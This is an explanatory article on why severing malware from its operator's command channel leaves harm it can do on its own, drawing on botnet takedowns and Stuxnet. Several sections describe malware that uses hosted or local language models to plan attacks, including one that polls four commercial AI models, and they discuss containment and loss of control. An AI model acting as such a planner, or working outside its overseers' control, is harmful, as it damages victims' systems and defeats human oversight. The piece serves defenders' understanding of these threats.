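# Why cutting a system off from its operator does not remove autonomous threat capability

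## What does it mean to cut a system off from its operator?

Cutting a hostile computer program off from the people who run it stops them from sending it new orders and receiving its reports. The program can still do any harm that does not depend on those orders or reports.

In a typical intrusion, someone gets a program onto a company's machines and then steers it remotely, sending an instruction, reading the result and choosing the next instruction. Whoever launches the program and gives it orders is its *operator*. The link between them is the *command channel*, known in security writing as command and control, or C2. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines C2 as what adversaries use to communicate with systems they control inside a victim's network. Closing this channel is a standard move in network defence. If the program does nothing without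 an order, a defender who finds and closes the channel also stops the program.

Many programs do act without an order, though, and the amount of work that passes through the channel has changed over time. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a paper on malware that runs on small language models, describes how early malware needed the attacker's direct involvement, while later families automated their spread, execution and contact with the attacker. Language-model agents can now pick a tool, read the result and adjust. Not every step reduced the operator's role. Botnets, which the paper counts as an important step, let an attacker command large numbers of compromised machines together, and that probably made the channel more valuable to attackers.

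Engineers want lawful machines to keep working when a link drops, so independence from a channel is not a sign of bad intent. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed intermittent communications among the operational problems that autonomy can ease.

### Which harm, and against which defences

*Threat capability* here means the ability to cause a particular harm, so the term is nearly useless until someone names the harm. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. These differ a good deal in what they need from outside the system. A program can destroy files without sending anything out, but it can disclose information only by getting it to somebody. A program whose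 outside links are closed can therefore keep all of its capability for destruction and lose its capability for disclosure.

Locking a hospital's files for ransom may require no communication channel, but bargaining over the payment requires one. Closing the channel can therefore make the crime unprofitable and still leave the hospital's files locked.

Security specialists distinguish such cases with a *threat model*, a statement of who could do what harm, by what means, against which defences. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of a piece of data, a machine or a whole environment. The simplest threat model for this question has a program already running inside a site, an operator outside it, and a defender who can close links but has not yet found and removed the program. A defender who can wipe the machine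 has much less reason to care about its links.

### Three links that go by one name

Cutting a system off can mean cutting its link to its operator, to an outside AI provider, or to outside networks in general. Cutting one of these links may leave the others working.

The operator's link carries orders and reports. A program that runs without new orders is *unattended*, whether or not it has a network connection.

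A program has a link to an AI provider only if it uses an outside model to choose its actions. A language model on its own produces text. To act, it needs an *agent scaffold*, the software that lets it take actions, read the results and continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaffolding similarly, as the tools an agent uses plus the code that joins them to the model. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and the scaffold must contact it over the internet for each decision. A *local model* runs on a machine at hand, with no provider involved. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People often confuse this with "local", but an open-weight model can also run on a provider's servers, which makes it a hosted model. Publishing the weights increases the number of people who could run the model locally.

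Outside networks connect a system to more than its operator, including downloads, websites and other organisations' machines. A system with no connection to networks outside its site is *offline*. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. *Outbound monitoring*, a milder measure, means watching or filtering the traffic that leaves a machine or site.

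Malware can run without an operator and still depend on a network connection. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that handles its own command and control without an operator. Researchers at Cisco's Talos security group found it. According to *CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that asks four AI models what to do next* (Paganini, 2026), four commercial AI models vote on its next move, so it relies on outside companies for its decisions. Closing an operator's link would do little to a program of that design, while closing its link to the models would remove the source of its plans. The practical importance of this is still unclear, because nobody has confirmed that attackers ever deployed the malware, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026).

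Conversely, a system can be offline and still have an operator who can reach it. MITRE's catalogue lists command through removable media, in which a storage device carries orders between a disconnected network and a connected one. Someone inside the building could also type the orders in. An air gap removes the network link, but it may only make the operator's link slower and more awkward.

### Four things a harm needs

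Suppose a program is to erase a firm's customer records. This requires a *goal*, which is the outcome the program's steps lead towards, and a *plan*, which is a sequence of steps that ends with the records gone. It also requires the *means to act*, which are software that can carry out the steps and a computer to run it on, and *access to the target*, which is a path to the machine that holds the records and permission on that machine to delete them.

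Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, describe a cyber threat by the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. For AI systems that escape human control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Both schemes put planning and tools together under "capability". That is reasonable when assessing an adversary as a whole, but a defender at the network boundary needs to separate them. A program can have every tool it needs and still be stuck because it lacks a next step, which may come over a different link from the one that delivered the tools.

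An operator can use the link to supply any of the four, by naming a new target, dictating the next step, sending more software or handing over a password. The operator can also supply all of them before launch. The Defense Science Board describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision within set boundaries, and the system can still make that decision after it loses contact with the operator. Cutting the link therefore removes only what the operator had not yet sent.

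The link to a model provider mainly supplies the plan. A hosted model can work out steps, break a broad goal into narrower ones, and write code for a step, which adds to the program's means. The goal itself normally comes from whoever set the program up, and the model cannot give the program access to a server that the program's machine cannot reach.

Outside networks provide means, through downloads, and access when the target is somewhere else. They also usually carry the program's links to its operator and its model. Cutting all outside traffic therefore tends to remove the operator, the model and the outside networks together. If the program then stops, a defender may think it stopped because it lost its operator, when it was waiting for a model's answer or a download.

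### The same harm with three programs

In this example, the customer records are on a server in the firm's own building, and a hostile program is on another machine there. The program can already reach the server and has the rights to delete files on it, so only the links vary.

One version of the program, the order-taker, waits for each order. After reporting that it has arrived, it does nothing until the operator tells it to look for servers. It then sends back what it found and waits again.

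Another version, the list-follower, carries instructions that its operator wrote before launch. If a server with a certain name is present, erase the records on it; otherwise do nothing. This is *scripted autonomy*, acting without orders by following steps and conditions fixed in advance. (Stuxnet, the program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, is the famous case.)

The planner has a goal, a scaffold and a language model. It checks what is on the network, chooses a step based on what it finds, and uses the result to choose the next step. This is called *generated planning*.

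The links can be cut one after another, with each cut left in place, starting with the operator's. Without the operator, the order-taker finishes its current order and then sits idle, while the other programs keep running because they don't need further orders. Cutting the model provider's link next stops a planner whose model is hosted, but doesn't affect the list-follower, which uses no model. Cutting all remaining outside traffic changes little more, because the records and every step needed to erase them are inside the building.

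| Program | Operator's link cut | Provider's link cut too | All outside networks cut too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-taker | Stops after its last order | Stopped | Stopped |
| List-follower | Can erase the records | Can erase the records | Can erase the records |
| Planner, hosted model | Can erase the records | Stops for want of a next step | Stopped |
| Planner, local model | Can erase the records | Can erase the records | Can erase the records, using what is on site |

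"Can" is the right word in these cells because a list may contain a mistake and a model may choose badly, whether or not the system has a network connection.

The results also apply only to this harm. If the aim were instead to copy the records to a competitor, cutting all outside networks would stop every program in the table unless someone carried the data out by hand. Cutting only the operator's link would stop the copying if that link were the only way out, but otherwise it might not.

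Definitions differ on whether the list-follower is autonomous. Stroppa (2023), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper on international law, uses the term for cyber capabilities "able to operate without real-time human intervention", which covers both the list-follower and the planner. The Defense Science Board's definition is narrower. It classes a system as automated if it follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation, and as autonomous only if it can "independently compose and select among different courses of action". Stroppa's definition is more useful for working out what a system can still do once its channel to the operator is closed, because the list-follower can run without its operator just as well as the planner can.

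The Board's distinction matters when the site is not as the operator expected. Say the firm moved its records last week to a server with a different name. The list-follower checks for the old name, finds nothing and does nothing. Its operator could have corrected the list in a minute but can no longer reach the program. The planner may search for the records and may find them. After losing the channel, then, a scripted program can handle only the surprises its author foresaw, while a planner can still handle some others for as long as it has a working model. That flexibility also means the operator cannot be sure in advance what the planner will do, and after the cut the operator cannot call it back.

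### What the claim does not assert

A cut-off system is less capable than a connected one. It gets no corrections or new tools, and its operator learns nothing from its failures. A planner that runs on a model small enough for an office computer will usually plan worse than one that uses a provider's best model. Some capability can still remain, and how much depends on the harm and on what the program already carries.

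Losing an operator also differs from what AI researchers call loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves that phrase for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The list-following program in the office has lost its operator, but the firm can still switch off the machine it runs on once somebody identifies that machine. If the program does erase the records, it will have done what its operator wanted.

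Isolation can still help. It is a form of *containment*, which covers any measure that limits what a system can reach or affect, such as cutting network links, withholding permissions, or building a *box*, a design meant to let an AI affect the world only through a few controlled outputs. In the example, cutting every outside link stops two of the four programs from erasing the records. Removing the infected machine's permission to delete files on the server would stop all four without cutting any outside link, provided they found no other way to get that permission.

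## What do defenders gain by watching and cutting the command channel?

On a company network, a hostile program that relies on outside commands usually has to send traffic out through the company's own equipment to get them. Attackers can disguise this traffic but can't do without it, so defenders have something to look for even when they don't know how the program got in.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, built this into a general model of defence at Lockheed Martin, the US defence company. They described an intrusion as a *kill chain*, a term from US military targeting, with seven stages:

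1. Reconnaissance: the intruders choose and study a target.
2. Weaponization: they hide malicious code in a file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: they get the file to the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by means of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruders' server, and they begin to steer it.
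7. Actions on objectives: the intruders do what they came for, typically copying data out.

Intruders have to complete every earlier stage to reach the last one, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain". The sixth stage is the defenders' last chance to stop an intrusion before it does harm. The paper gives five countermeasures for this stage, more than for any other. Defenders can detect, block, interrupt, slow down or redirect the traffic.

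The command channel is still a late place to stop an attack. A defender who first notices an intruder at stage six has to assume that the first five stages worked, and Hutchins and colleagues mostly wanted to move detection earlier. Their main evidence is a case from March 2009, when Lockheed Martin's incident team caught three rounds of malicious email from the same attackers. The third round used a software flaw unknown to both the vendor and the defenders, but it failed because the attackers reused an internet address from the second round and the defenders stopped the email on delivery. The program inside the email was also unchanged, so it would have reported to a server the defenders already knew. This is only one case, chosen by the company that ran the defence. Still, it seems right that attackers reuse servers and tools because new ones cost money, so each server that defenders learn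 to recognise makes the next attempt more expensive.

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists eighteen techniques for command and control, which it treats as one of an attacker's aims rather than a step in a fixed sequence. One entry covers fallback channels, which attackers keep in case the main one fails, so blocking a single address may not close the channel. Another covers tool transfer, because the link that carries orders often carries software as well. A defender who closes the whole channel stops both the orders and the software sent over it.

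The Lockheed Martin analysts expected one break to be enough partly because they were writing about patient espionage groups, whose malware "requires manual interaction rather than conduct activity automatically". Such a group works by hand through the command channel and can do little once the channel closes. The paper mentions self-spreading code only briefly, as an older danger that antivirus software had significantly reduced.

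### What defenders learn from the channel

Blocking the traffic at one company protects that company. Defenders can learn much more by replacing the operator's server with their own, called a *sinkhole*, so that infected machines contact them instead. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the records of one such sinkhole, for a worm called Conficker. Researchers had worked out which web addresses the infected machines would try each day. Defenders took legal control of those addresses and pointed them at servers that logged the internet address and time of every attempt.

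A sinkhole helps defenders detect infections because it sends the program's requests for orders to a known address. *Disrupting Glassworm* describes how the US security company CrowdStrike acted against a botnet that targeted software developers. Every infected machine now contacts one harmless address that CrowdStrike runs, so any organisation that finds this address in its network logs knows it has an infected machine.

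Counting the machines is harder. Internet providers often move a customer from one address to another, so the same machine can appear in the log many times. The Conficker log held 223 million different addresses for 2009, when estimates of the number of infected computers ran from five to thirteen million. Asghari and colleagues partly corrected for this by counting addresses hour by hour. They still missed some infected machines behind firewalls that block outgoing traffic, because those machines couldn't reach the sinkhole.

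Police who seize the operator's servers can get better records. When the FBI acted against the Qakbot botnet in August 2023, it obtained the operators' own database, which listed over 700,000 infections in 230 countries. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) shared parts of it so that people could investigate old infections. Investigators can also use such records to find people. One database helped Europol find a botnet's customers, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*. Operation Endgame, Europol's long-running campaign against the malware that gives other criminals access to systems, has also recovered a lot of what the malware stole, including 27 million login credentials in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*).

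Defenders who capture a command channel can also use it to remove malware. The FBI used its access to Qakbot to delete the malware from victims' computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Blocking Qakbot's servers alone would not have given defenders this route to the infected machines.

### Cut off but still infected

Defenders cut Conficker's command channel, but most of the machines stayed infected. The worm began to spread between Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for instructions. Because the author needed to own only one of the day's addresses, the defenders had to hold all of them. Software companies, academics and the bodies that run internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block every address first.

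Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that nearly a million computers moved to the new version despite the block. In April 2009, machines running that version downloaded a fraud ring's fake antivirus program. The ring took in $72 million, and police arrested several people linked to it in 2011.

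Apart from such lapses, the block held. Members of the Working Group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet and their biggest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned. Five to thirteen million machines still had the older versions after a year. Nearly a million were still infected after six years, long after the attackers had abandoned them. Asghari and colleagues compared clean-up in 62 countries and found that national centres set up to help owners had made no visible difference.

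This was less bad for the owners than it sounds, because Conficker mostly spread and waited for orders. Without them, an infected machine did little else, like the order-taker in the office example. But Conficker needed no orders to spread or to weaken a computer's defences. It switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus products, and those changes did not depend on its author still being around. Asghari and colleagues found that some of the same machines also carried GameoverZeus, a different botnet's malware.

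Defenders also have to keep paying to maintain a block. In late 2008, after the control servers of a spam botnet called Srizbi went down, the security firm FireEye and its partners registered the addresses that Srizbi's machines would try next. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the botnet's operators regained control.

Police tried to both watch and cut the command channel of Emotet, malware that criminals used to install other malware, including ransomware. In January 2021 police forces in several countries took over its servers, from which they identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since the previous April. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how they replaced the malware on those servers with their own file, which the infected machines then fetched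 in a routine update. The file cut the machines off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, so a disconnected computer could still be running a password stealer.

The police also used an update to make Emotet uninstall itself on 25 April, which removed it from roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021). The clean-up didn't stop the people who could build another botnet, and by November Emotet was back. Its operators didn't need the old machines, because another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it already controlled, as The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company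 Check Point, wrote that the takedown had removed 94% of TrickBot's core servers, but that they had counted more than 140,000 victims since. They also found that Emotet's activity was back to at least half its January level within weeks of its return.

Repeat takedowns are common, so a single success is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Police acted against StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026. Europol and nine countries targeted it again in November, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). *Europol Takes Down Three Malware Networks, Uncovers 6.4 Million Stolen Credentials* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the November operation seized 235 servers across three malware networks.

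### How much of the harm needs a new order

Cutting the command channel is a very good defence against botnets that do almost nothing except carry out new orders. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices, mostly ones such as cameras, video recorders and routers. Their operators sold denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working, and someone has to name the target for each attack. Court documents cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to one of the four, Aisuru. An infected camera that receives no further commands has no target to attack, even if its owner never cleans it.

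Sality, a botnet first seen in 2003, was harder to deal with because it had no central server to seize. Infected machines passed orders and software to one another. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike and law enforcement agencies cut it off by joining that network and replacing the infected machines' contacts with sinkholes. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the number of machines at over 15,000. Europol's far larger figures, in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), measure different things: up to one million machines at the botnet's peak, and more than 11 million internet addresses over its lifetime.

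Sality's operator can no longer send anything to those machines. For the previous eight years, though, the operator had mainly sent a program that waits for the user to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one of the operator's. When the user pastes the address and makes a payment, the money goes to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way. As CrowdStrike describes it, the theft needs no further orders, so closing the command channel would not stop it.

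CrowdStrike warned owners that malware already on their systems "remains active" and that they should remove it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* treats removal as a separate job, in which Shadowserver works with internet providers and national response teams to find infections and help victims. New infections may appear in the meantime, because Sality spread by attaching itself to other programs, which carried it through shared folders and removable drives. CrowdStrike notes that this took no effort from the operator.

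### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two outbreaks in 2017 fit the kill chain much less well, because nobody needed to steer the programs. WannaCry, which spread in May, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It moved between Windows computers by itself, through a flaw Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

Before doing any damage on a new machine, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. It stopped if it got an answer, and otherwise went on to encrypt files and look for more machines. A British security researcher noticed the address and registered it on the first day of the outbreak, as researchers often do to track malware. From then on, new copies that could reach the address shut themselves down.

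Blocking the web address that WannaCry contacted could leave a machine worse off, because the worm carried on if it got no answer. Administrators usually block an unfamiliar address when a suspicious program contacts it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told them not to block this one. If the worm got into an isolated network, it would also carry on unless a server inside the network answered. The address was not a command channel in the usual sense, since it carried no orders and WannaCry's operators had not registered it.

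NotPetya followed in June. Its operators planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so they needed an outside link to get it into the first victims' networks. Once inside, it spread from machine to machine, using passwords it found along the way and the flaw WannaCry had used, and made the computers it reached unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid had no working way to get their data back. It arrived with a target, a fixed set of steps, the software to carry them out and a means of gaining access to the next machine, so cutting it off from its operators would not have interrupted the attack.

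Defenders could still have broken the chain at other stages, by installing Microsoft's patch and limiting what one stolen password could open, so NotPetya is evidence only against relying on stage six. Cutting the channel works only if the program still needs something from outside to do harm. Conficker needed software from its author and Aisuru needed the name of a target, but WannaCry needed an outside answer only to stop, and NotPetya needed nothing more. After cutting the link, a defender often can't tell which kind of program is on the other side, because a program that has gone quiet may be waiting for orders or carrying out orders it already has.

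## What did Stuxnet do without its operators?

Stuxnet was a sabotage program aimed at the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. CyberScoop noted in 2025 that independent reports attribute it to the US and Israeli governments. An antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010, and in August Iran blocked the servers its operators had used to monitor and update it. Stuxnet still had its instructions, its software and its ways of spreading after the block.

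At least one program of this kind came before Stuxnet. The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers at the security company SentinelOne had found fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. It spread by itself so that every computer in a facility would give the same wrong answer.

### What the program was for

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers called controllers operated the valves and motors, and engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers. Stuxnet spread from one Windows computer to another until it reached one used to program the controllers it targeted.

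*Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the US security company Symantec, describes the oldest known version of Stuxnet, which was in circulation by November 2007. This version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The 1.x versions, which appeared from June 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead. McDonald and colleagues couldn't tell whether the valve attack had worked, but took the change of method as a sign that it had not done everything the attackers wanted.

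Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control system security, thinks the attackers never meant to wreck the plant all at once. Langner (2013) points out in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could have recovered from losing all the working ones. He believes the attackers wanted to shorten the machines' lives and leave Iranian engineers baffled by their own equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) gives a similar account of the valve attack, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the staff suspicious.

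Stuxnet had to limit the damage it caused without anyone supervising it. The early version waited about a month for the plant to reach steady operation. It then closed valves for a limited time, monitored the centrifuges, and stopped before the damage became catastrophic. The later versions were cruder. About once a month, they either ran the rotors too fast for fifteen minutes or slowed them down and sped them up again. The attackers had decided before launch when each version would start and stop.

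### Why everything went in before launch

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* of February 2011 attributes this design to the isolation of the computers that program industrial controllers, which often have no connection to the internet or even to the rest of the site's network. The attackers couldn't count on getting an order through to the target machine. "All the functionality required to sabotage a system was embedded directly" in Stuxnet, the analysts wrote. McDonald and colleagues likewise write that the early version was autonomous because it had to spread on networks with no internet access.

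So the operators supplied the goal, the plan and the means to act, all in advance. To reach the target, they relied partly on the program copying itself between computers and partly on people who didn't know they were helping. Langner thinks these people were mainly contractors, who connected their laptops and USB sticks to the plant's most critical systems as part of their job. Those devices were less well protected than the plant. The early version depended on people even more, because someone had to install it by hand or an engineer had to open an infected project file.

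Stuxnet had a command channel. An infected computer with internet access sent the operators its name, network addresses and Windows version, along with whether it had the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. The server could reply with a new program for that computer to run. McDonald and colleagues wrote that the early version "does not provide fine grained control to its authors", because it could only download new code and update itself. The channel in the 1.x versions was limited in much the same way.

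Symantec's analysts pointed out that the attackers could have sent any code they liked to a connected machine and run it, although the analysts had not seen them send any additional programs. But sending new code is a clumsy way to steer an attack. The operators could replace Stuxnet with a different version, but they had no commands for telling a running copy to wait, skip a step or choose another cascade.

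Updates also spread between computers within a site. When one infected computer found another on its network, they compared version numbers, and the one with the older version received the newer one. Symantec's analysts thought this was meant for computers that had no outside access but shared a network with computers that did. McDonald and colleagues add that a new version could arrive on an infected USB stick and then reach every other infected machine on the network, so an air gap would not have fully blocked updates.

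Stuxnet's operators seem to have controlled it mostly by releasing it again. Each copy logged the computers it had passed through, and Symantec's analysts used the logs from 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The operators had introduced different versions in three waves, which began in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010, and had infected one organisation in all three. Changing the target from valves to rotor speeds also took a new program, which someone had to get into the right organisations again.

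### What the August 2010 block cut off

Symantec's analysts began monitoring traffic to Stuxnet's command servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September they had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. New infections in Iran had stopped appearing in the count on 22 August. The analysts thought Iran had most likely blocked outgoing connections to the servers, rather than that Stuxnet had stopped spreading there. Langner also dates the block to August and attributes it to Iran's national telecommunications provider. From then on, he writes, "Stuxnet was all on its own, executing autonomously", as its makers had designed it to do.

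The block is close to a natural experiment, because Stuxnet stayed the same while its link to its operators closed. But Symantec counted a computer only if it contacted a command server, so the block would have removed Iranian machines from the count, and made Iran's problem appear to end in late August, whether or not Stuxnet was still spreading. Machines without internet access were never counted, and those probably included the ones next to the controllers.

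The attackers may have lost the channel before Iran blocked it. Stuxnet's two web addresses originally led to servers in Malaysia and Denmark, but by the time of the dossier someone had redirected them to keep the attackers from controlling infected computers. Symantec was already watching the traffic in July, which suggests the redirection came before the block. If so, by late August the block was mainly cutting Iranian computers off from defenders, who had been using those computers' reports to help warn infected organisations.

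Either way, the attackers lost the information Stuxnet had been sending them. Langner thinks they were keen to have it because it could identify contractors who worked at Natanz, those contractors' other clients, and perhaps secret Iranian nuclear sites. Stuxnet needed a way to send data out of Iran to provide this intelligence, but not to carry out the sabotage.

It is harder to show that Stuxnet went on damaging centrifuges after August. On 16 November 2010, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that no cascade at Natanz was enriching uranium. By 22 November, 28 cascades were running again. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, speculated that Stuxnet had caused the halt. If they were right, Stuxnet disrupted enrichment three months after the block. But they also allowed for some other event or problem, and Iran denied that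 any equipment had been destroyed, so the halt doesn't prove that Stuxnet was still working.

The better evidence comes from before the command servers were blocked. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet would have had to reach them on a removable drive, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). If Stuxnet broke centrifuges in 2009, while the servers were still working, it did so without live orders from outside, so the block changed very little for the machines that did the damage.

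### Why the makers could not call it off

Langner writes that Stuxnet's attackers "lacked the technical capability to call the attack off". He was responding to speculation, after Stuxnet became public, that they had considered ending the campaign and that a presidential decision had kept it going. Nothing in Stuxnet could disable its code on a controller it had already infected. Removing the code meant completely reprogramming the controller from a clean computer, which only the plant's own engineers were in a position to do. Langner says the attackers' one remaining option was to phone Natanz or Tehran.

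Symantec's inventory of Stuxnet includes a routine for uninstalling it from a Windows computer. This is consistent with Langner's point, which is about the controllers. Langner accepts that the attackers could have tried to stop Stuxnet from infecting more controllers while the channel was open. Controllers that already had the code would have kept running it.

The attackers might also have written a clean-up program and sent it out as an update. It would have had to reach the controllers by the same slow route as Stuxnet, on other people's laptops and USB sticks, and it might not have reached every machine that Stuxnet had. Once the channel had closed, they could no longer send it over the internet.

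The operators gave up most of their ability to stop the sabotage when they launched it, and they lost the rest when they lost the servers. For a defender, an open command channel was weak evidence that Stuxnet's operators were still in charge, because the channel was much better for starting attacks than for ending them.

### The dates built into it

Stuxnet's makers set version 0.5 to stop contacting its command servers on 11 January 2009 but to keep spreading until 4 July. They therefore intended it to spread for almost six months with no contact over the internet, and they planned this well before any defender cut the link. McDonald and colleagues found the gap between the two dates interesting but did not explain it. The makers may have thought the reports were no longer worth the risk of someone noticing the traffic.

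Stuxnet's operators compiled the replacement for version 0.5, the first known 1.x version, on 22 June 2009, twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading. The replacement infected its first computer about twelve hours later.

The 1.x versions were programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Stuxnet checked a computer's date before installing itself and quit if the deadline had passed. It also had smaller limits, such as deleting the copy on a USB stick after that copy had infected three computers. None of these limits required a message from an operator, so they would have kept working after the block.

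They were not a substitute for recall, however. When Iran blocked the servers, the 1.x versions still had 22 months left to infect new machines. The attackers could have sent out a version with an earlier date while they still had the channel, but any copy the update never reached would have kept the old date. The date also controlled only new infections. If Langner is right about the controllers, any that Stuxnet had already altered would have stayed altered after June 2012 until somebody reprogrammed them.

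### How it spread beyond its target

By late September 2010 Symantec had seen reports from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. Langner says a laptop could not have caught Stuxnet from an infected controller, because the controller held only the sabotage code, without the part of Stuxnet that spread. He therefore rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz when an engineer's laptop caught it from a controller and the engineer later went online.

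Langner's own explanation is that contractors carried Stuxnet out of Natanz, which would not have required an error. Stuxnet spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on USB sticks, never by trying random internet addresses, and its makers may have expected this to keep it fairly close to the target. But contractors at Natanz had other clients. One of them might take an infected laptop to a cement plant, for example, where contractors from other firms would pick up Stuxnet and carry it to their own clients. Sooner or later someone on an infected machine would connect remotely to a company network on another continent. Symantec's analysts found 1,800 different network domains among the 12,000 infections they traced, and they also attributed this to organisations working with one another.

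Most of these computers were only carriers, because Stuxnet altered controllers only when it detected the specific system it was built to target. Their owners still had to remove the infection. Langner thinks the attackers expected and accepted this spread, given how closely they monitored it, and Symantec's analysts thought the attackers may have considered it necessary for reaching the target. The makers' limits applied to how Stuxnet spread, so it could stay within all of them and still reach computers on the other side of the world.

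### What the attackers had to pay for in advance

Stuxnet's autonomy was scripted, so its makers had to decide in advance what it would do. Symantec's analysts, who labelled their account as speculation, guessed that this work took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. They thought the developers would have needed the plans of the plant's control system and a copy of its equipment to test their code on.

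Langner believes the tests must have gone further. Centrifuges behave differently when they are empty, so the attackers would have needed a working cascade with real uranium gas in it. They also needed excellent intelligence. Albright, Brannan and Walrond write that if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew which devices regulated the centrifuge motors there, a detail unknown to IAEA inspectors.

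The attackers spent this money on a plan for one plant as it was when they studied it. The early version was written for cascades of fifteen stages, with a set number of centrifuges in each. Iran later changed the number of stages and centrifuges in a cascade, and Langner says this alone would have made the valve attack useless. Like the list-follower in the office example, Stuxnet needed the attackers to notice the change and write another version.

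Unattended sabotage can cost less than Stuxnet did. Langner argues that much of the expense came from targeting a secret plant with no close equivalent elsewhere, and from trying to damage it without the staff realising. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers. Attackers willing to accept cruder, less reliable results could reuse what they learned at one site against many others, and Langner does not think they would need a state's resources.

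### How much damage it did

Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected at Natanz, and Langner concedes that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Estimates of the setback to Iran's nuclear programme range from more than five years to none.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond report that in late 2009 or early 2010 Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the highest number it had installed at the plant. Most of the trouble was in one section, where Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades. Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet could well have been the reason. Stuxnet's settings included a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly that of the Iranian centrifuge.

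They were cautious about this, however, because Iran's centrifuges broke often even without sabotage, up to ten per cent a year, and the section in question might have had a bad batch of parts. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment that Stuxnet looked for. Iranian officials had little reason to be frank, and their accounts conflicted. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that an attack had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", while Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that vigilance had prevented any harm.

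Langner wrote at the end of 2010 that Iran had probably lost far more than 984 centrifuges, the number in six cascades, and that the next inspection would make this clear. The next analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, published in February 2011, still put the loss at about 1,000. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*, the Institute thought the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of replacements, but had not stopped Iran from adding to its stock of enriched uranium.

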